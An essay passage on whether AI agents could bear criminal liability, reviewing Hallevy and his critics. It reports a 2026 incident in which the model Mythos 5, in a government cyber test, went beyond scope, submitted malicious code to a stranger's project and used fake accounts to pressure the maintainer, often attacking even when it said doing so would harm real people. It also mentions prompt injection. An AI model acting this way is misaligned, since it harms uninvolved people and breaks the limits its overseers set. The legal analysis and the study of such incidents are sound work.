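Defendants have already escaped conviction by blaming software. Kingston describes a British teenager accused of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a computer with traffic until it stops working. His lawyer argued that a Trojan, a malicious program hidden on the teenager's computer, had carried out the attack and then erased itself. The jury accepted that this might be true. The defence also succeeded in another British case, where a computer containing indecent pictures of children had eleven Trojans on it.

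The jury had a reasonable doubt about the teenager's guilt; no rule transferred his liability to the Trojan. Cumulative liability does not remove such doubts. AI agents could make this defence more believable, because users choose so few of the steps an agent takes.

Giannini and Kwik warn of the opposite risk, that the law may make scapegoats of humans who could not have foreseen or controlled what the machine did.

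### Two proposals that keep liability with humans

Krook would change the law for humans instead of convicting machines, partly because he doubts that punishing an AI agent is feasible. He is concerned with agents that hire people through online platforms. An agent planning a terrorist attack could pay one person to buy fertiliser, another to rent storage space and a third to buy tickets to a sporting event. Each task is legal, and none of the three would know about the plan. This reverses Hallevy's first model, because the humans are the innocent agents and the machine is the planner. Hallevy could treat the machine as the perpetrator, but Krook holds that an AI agent cannot have criminal intent, so nobody may be liable if the user never wanted a crime either.

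Krook works through five scenarios with four parties in each: the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired human. Of the 20 outcomes, he finds the party clearly liable in one and not liable in nine. The other ten depend on knowledge, intent or negligence. These figures exaggerate the gap in liability, because five of the nine are for the AI agent, which he has already ruled out as an offender, and an innocent developer leaves no gap if the user is guilty. In his most troubling scenario, a user tells an agent to make lots of money and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, using hired humans who may not know what they are joining.

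He proposes strict liability for users and hired humans when the risk is common knowledge, and for developers when the risk is to society as a whole. He would also make it a crime to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. One of his precedents for strict liability is the Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal can be liable for harm without being at fault. However, that Act is about compensation, and a criminal conviction without fault is harder to justify than an order to pay for an injury.

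Krook also draws on an Australian approach that finds a corporation's state of mind in its systems, policies and practices. A court using this approach in the Philadelphia case would examine how Anthropic set up its tests on live websites and what safeguards it used. The court would not have to find an employee who knew about the tip.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose using evidence about an AI system to assess the people behind it. They treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for a standard of care. Hallevy argues from similar features that the machine itself has mens rea, whereas Mukherjee and Chang use them to find human fault without giving AI legal personhood. They also map the causal links between AI systems and their developers, deployers and users, so that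 a court can divide responsibility among the humans.

In one of Mukherjee and Chang's examples, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user's request was too general to show an intention to copy anything. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to look past the machine's operations to the human choices that shaped them.

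This method should work best for safeguards, because people decide which ones to install. A machine's goals are a less reliable guide to human intent, especially when it adopts a step nobody chose for it. In the Philadelphia case, the method might show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, but not that anyone there knew Claude would send the tip, which the Pennsylvania offence requires.

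## Whether meeting the elements is enough: defences, blame and punishment

A seven-year-old who takes a toy from a shop, knowing that it belongs to the shop and intending to keep it, meets both elements of theft, but most countries would not convict her. The same can be true of an adult with a severe mental illness. Hallevy raised these exemptions in 2010 because they look like counterexamples to his claim that the two elements are enough.

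Hallevy replies that the reasons for the exemptions don't cover a working AI system. One reason for exempting children is to protect them from the harm of criminal proceedings and deal with them in other ways. He asks whether any such alternative exists for machines. An older reason is that children cannot understand that what they did was wrong. Courts came to treat this as a presumption that a prosecutor could rebut by proving that the child could tell right from wrong. Hallevy writes that most AI algorithms can analyse what is permitted and what is forbidden.

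His evidence for that ability is a 2008 paper about a simulator for controlling a wheeled robot. Such a robot might stay out of an area that its program marks as forbidden, but that wouldn't show that it understands wrongdoing, any more than learning to stay away from the oven shows that a toddler does.

On mental illness, Hallevy mentions the inability to tell right from wrong and the inability to control impulses. He sees no reason why a properly working algorithm would fail to use all its capabilities to analyse the data it receives.

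This reply creates a problem for Hallevy's argument even if he is right about the machines. If a child escapes liability because she cannot understand that theft is wrong, then criminal law requires more of offenders than the act and mental state in the definition of theft. Hallevy avoids this by treating defences as negative elements, which must be absent for liability. That is a reasonable way to describe the law, but it makes the capacity to understand wrongdoing a condition of liability, which is close to what his critics say.

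### Malfunctions, viruses and orders

Hallevy calls it an interesting legal question whether a malfunctioning algorithm could have an insanity defence. The parallel is natural if, say, a damaged chip distorts what a robot perceives. The parallel is harder to apply to a system that learned its bad behaviour in training. A psychiatrist can compare a defendant with healthy people, but a court would need some idea of a healthy AI system. Defining "healthy" as behaving as the developer intended would leave few machines to convict. Every crime the developer did not want would be a malfunction, and if the developer did want the crime, the machine may be an innocent agent under Hallevy's first model.

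Hallevy suggests that a virus in an AI system's operating system could count as intoxication. The nearest current equivalent is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file in the hope that an AI agent will follow them. This is more like deception than intoxication, because it leaves the agent's abilities intact and gives it misleading text. Similarly, a nurse who gives the wrong drug because someone swapped the labels is an innocent agent who has been deceived, not intoxicated.

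Hallevy thinks some defences apply to machines unchanged, because they depend on the situation rather than on who the offender is. In his example, the police order a robot to make an arrest that is unlawful but not manifestly so. The robot escapes liability for obeying, just as a human officer would.

### A model that called its own attack harmful

An incident in July 2026 tests Hallevy's assumption that a working system uses its abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine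 of 43 runs, the model exceeded the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined how the model understood its situation. The researchers went back to the point where it was about to submit the code and made up to 16 edits to the summary of its earlier work. These edits suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The researchers then either let the model continue, with simulated responses to its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and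 the scope of the test.

With about four edits, Mythos 5, when asked, said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

Mythos 5 would probably pass the test that courts applied to children, since it could identify the attack as wrong. But Hallevy also assumed that a properly working system would use that ability, and Mythos 5 often didn't, although it had no obvious fault.

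The answers and the attacks came from separate runs, so the result doesn't show that Mythos 5 knew an attack was wrong while carrying it out. That would have helped Hallevy, since a human who did the same would be an ordinary offender. While attacking, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the maintainer was simulated, and often it didn't reason about harm at all. Some of its grounds were poor. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues think this supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which the model wrongly concludes that its approach to the task is acceptable. As with the false tip in Philadelphia, a prosecutor would still have to address what the model apparently took the situation to be.

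An insanity defence looks weak here. Some versions, including the Model Penal Code's, cover people who cannot conform their conduct to the law. But Mythos 5 attacked in only three of 25 samples when the researchers kept the 16 edits and added a section to the summary with the words "DO NOT ATTACK". A plain prohibition usually stopped it, even though information that a real person would be harmed did not.

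### The culpability objection

That pattern would trouble critics who think that liability requires culpability, and that an offender must therefore be able to respond to moral reasons. An essay in the European Review of Books calls the culpability principle the moral foundation of twentieth-century criminal law doctrine.

Hallevy replies that morality is not a condition of criminal liability. This is true of individual acts. A doctor who ends a dying patient's life out of compassion can be guilty of murder, even if many people think she did the right thing. But the objection concerns the offender's capacity for moral understanding. The law exempts the seven-year-old because she may not understand why theft is wrong, not because her theft was morally acceptable. Hallevy's reply shows that courts can convict people who did nothing immoral, but it leaves open whether they can convict something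 incapable of moral understanding.

Abbott and Sarch, legal scholars at the University of Surrey, use a less demanding idea of culpability. They define it as a guilty mind that involves insufficient regard for values the law protects, and they say culpability in this legal sense can differ from moral blameworthiness. They do not claim that AI systems have genuine moral responsibility.

An agent that continues an attack unchanged after learning that its target is a real person shows insufficient regard for that person, at least in its behaviour. This argument for machine liability seems more promising than Hallevy's own because it doesn't depend on the agent having feelings. But to adopt it, he would have to accept that criminal liability requires culpability.

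### Whether convicting a machine would serve a purpose

Ying Hu also thinks that robots could be criminals, but she criticises Hallevy for not asking whether the reasons for imposing criminal liability apply to them. Her criticism is largely fair. He does say that liability would make people less afraid of AI and help society to control it, but in his main argument he treats meeting the elements of an offence as enough for conviction.

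Hu (2019), in *Robot Criminals*, argues that labelling a robot a criminal can censure what it did and ease the emotional harm to its victims. She says it might also help identify culpable humans and give people who deal with robots a reason to police themselves. She adds that a robot may do something wrong without any human being sufficiently at fault.

Hu would treat robots this way only if they can make moral decisions, act on them and communicate the reasons behind them. Mythos 5 does badly on this combination, because it often acted against the judgement it gave when the researchers asked. A court could treat that as hypocrisy, which people readily blame in humans. It could also conclude that the answers are weak evidence of why the model attacked, in which case the model doesn't meet Hu's condition.

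Abbott and Sarch, who call Hallevy perhaps the best-known defender of punishing AI, concentrate on what they call "Hard AI Crimes". In these cases a machine functionally commits a crime and no identifiable person acted with criminal culpability. They consider an "eligibility challenge", the objection that a machine with no guilty mind is not eligible for punishment, and set out three possible answers:

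- *Respondeat superior*, the rule that makes an employer answerable for an employee's acts, suggests a way to attribute a human's mental state to the machine.
- The offence could be one of strict liability.
- A court could analyse the machine's own mens rea directly.

The first answer is least useful in Hard AI Crimes, where Abbott and Sarch most need an answer, because there may be no guilty human mind to attribute. Hallevy cannot use the second for simple machines, since he requires a capacity for awareness even in strict liability offences. The remaining answer, direct analysis, is essentially his own approach and faces the same doubts about whether machines understand anything.

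Abbott and Sarch accept that there is a coherent theoretical case for punishing AI, and that doing so could deter crime and express condemnation. They still conclude that it is not justified, because it would require radical legal changes and could cause conceptual confusion, "spillover" onto innocent people and "rights creep", where machines that can be defendants start to acquire rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for humans, perhaps with wider civil liability. Their argument is harder for Hallevy to answer than a denial that machines can have mens rea, because it would hold even if he were right that AI can meet the elements of a crime.

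Giannini classes Hallevy as an "expansionist", along with Hu, and puts Abbott and Sarch among the moderates. She also calls Hallevy "the AI 'Believer'", which suits a writer who cited an algorithm with the thinking abilities of a cat. The nickname is less apt for his theory, which depends at least as much on his view that criminal law requires little of an offender.

### The comparison with corporations

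Hallevy's main precedent is the corporation. He writes that corporations in their modern form have existed since the 14th century, but that for hundreds of years the law held that they could not commit crimes. He dates the first English decision holding a corporation criminally liable to 1635. Corporations have neither bodies nor souls, yet lawyers found ways for them to meet the elements of an offence and to serve a sentence. He asks why AI entities should be different.

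The comparison does show that a defendant need not be human, or even conscious, so criminal law is not limited to humans by definition. But the 1635 case concerned the repair of a bridge, which an organisation can neglect without anyone having a guilty mind.

When a corporation is charged with an offence that requires mens rea, courts have usually attributed the mens rea of its human members to it. Under the Model Penal Code, for example, a company is guilty of most serious crimes only if its board or a senior manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated them. An AI system has no members. A court could perhaps attribute the guilt of the developer or user to the system, but it could already convict that person. If every human is innocent, there is no human guilt to attribute to the system.

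Hu's version of the argument avoids borrowing. She compares a robot's moral algorithms with a corporation's internal decision structure, and argues that acts resulting from those algorithms are done for the robot's own reasons. Abbott and Sarch similarly point out that a corporation can be charged when its defective procedures cause harm that is hard to trace to any individual's wrongdoing.

This is a better argument, and it fits legal systems where courts look for fault in a company's policies and culture. Even there, people write and follow the procedures, and can recognise when the procedures are wrong. A company convicted of dumping waste can dismiss the manager responsible and rewrite its rules, and its directors have a reason to do so because the company pays the fine. Corporate liability works largely by influencing these people, so it provides little evidence about what would happen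 if a court convicted something with no people in it.

### Converting human punishments

Hallevy thinks punishment can be adapted to machines as it was to corporations. He first works out what a punishment fundamentally means for a human, then asks how it would affect an AI entity, and finally looks for a practical measure that has the same meaning.

| Punishment | What it means for a human | Hallevy's equivalent for an AI entity |
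|---|---|---|
| Death | Loss of life, and no chance to reoffend | Deletion of the software |
| Imprisonment | Loss of liberty | A fixed period out of use |
| Suspended sentence | Threat of prison after another offence | The same threat, entered in the official record |
| Community service | Compulsory work for the public | Compulsory work for the public |
| Fine | Loss of property | Payment if it owns property, otherwise work for the public |

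Deletion works best for a single robot whose software exists nowhere else. But a developer can run the same model on thousands of computers at once and keep backups. If the developer has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves), other people may have copies that no court can find.

Copying also makes it unclear which entity is the offender. In the institute's test, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs. If the offender is the model, a court that withdrew it would take it from everyone because of a minority of runs. If the offender is a single run, it ended long before any trial. Hallevy notes that a suspended sentence requires the records to identify the entity exactly, but every other punishment in his scheme requires this too.

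Some of the burden of punishing an AI system would fall on other people. Hallevy describes a medical AI's freedom as its freedom to take part in surgery, so imprisoning it would mean barring it from surgery for a period. The hospital would lose the use of the system, and patients might wait longer. Community service would similarly cost the owner whatever the system could have earned in that time.

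A threat of punishment deters those who expect to be caught and want to avoid the penalty. A current model could read about its possible sentence and take it into account, but it is unclear whether it would act to avoid a month out of use, particularly if other copies carried on working. Developers can also retrain a model to change its behaviour without needing a conviction. The deterrence Abbott and Sarch have in mind would more likely work through humans. A company that could lose its best model has a good reason to test it carefully, though a large fine on the company would give it the same reason without the need to convict the software.

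Copies are less of a problem if the aim is to express blame, because a court can publicly condemn what a model did even if other copies survive. Hu hopes this would ease the harm to victims, but whether it would is an empirical question. A bereaved family might find some comfort in a guilty verdict, or might be insulted to see a court condemn a program while its maker sells the next version. The essay in the European Review of Books describes the culpability principle as a victory of rationality over the urge to blame, and presents robot offenders as a new challenge to that urge. If that is right, the comfort people get from blaming a machine may be a poor reason to convict it.

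### The law in December 2026

No country is known to hold AI systems criminally liable as of December 2026, and several US states have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Since 2024, Utah has prohibited government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI.

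In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause, a proposal about compensation, not crime. The Parliament had changed its position by October 2020, when it declared in a resolution on civil liability that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". Both resolutions were non-binding.

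The Law Commission for England and Wales, the official body that recommends law reforms, explained in a 2025 discussion paper that AI systems currently have no separate legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. It also raised the possibility of granting legal personality to some AI systems in future.

These rules are a problem for Hallevy's claim that direct liability fits within the current definitions of criminal law. Offences generally apply to a "person". The Model Penal Code, which he cites as authority for his two elements, defines that word as including humans and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations. The word "including" leaves a little room for argument, but to charge Mythos 5, an American prosecutor would first have to persuade a court that software is a person. In Idaho, North Dakota or Utah, that would almost certainly fail before the court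 considered what the model knew or intended.
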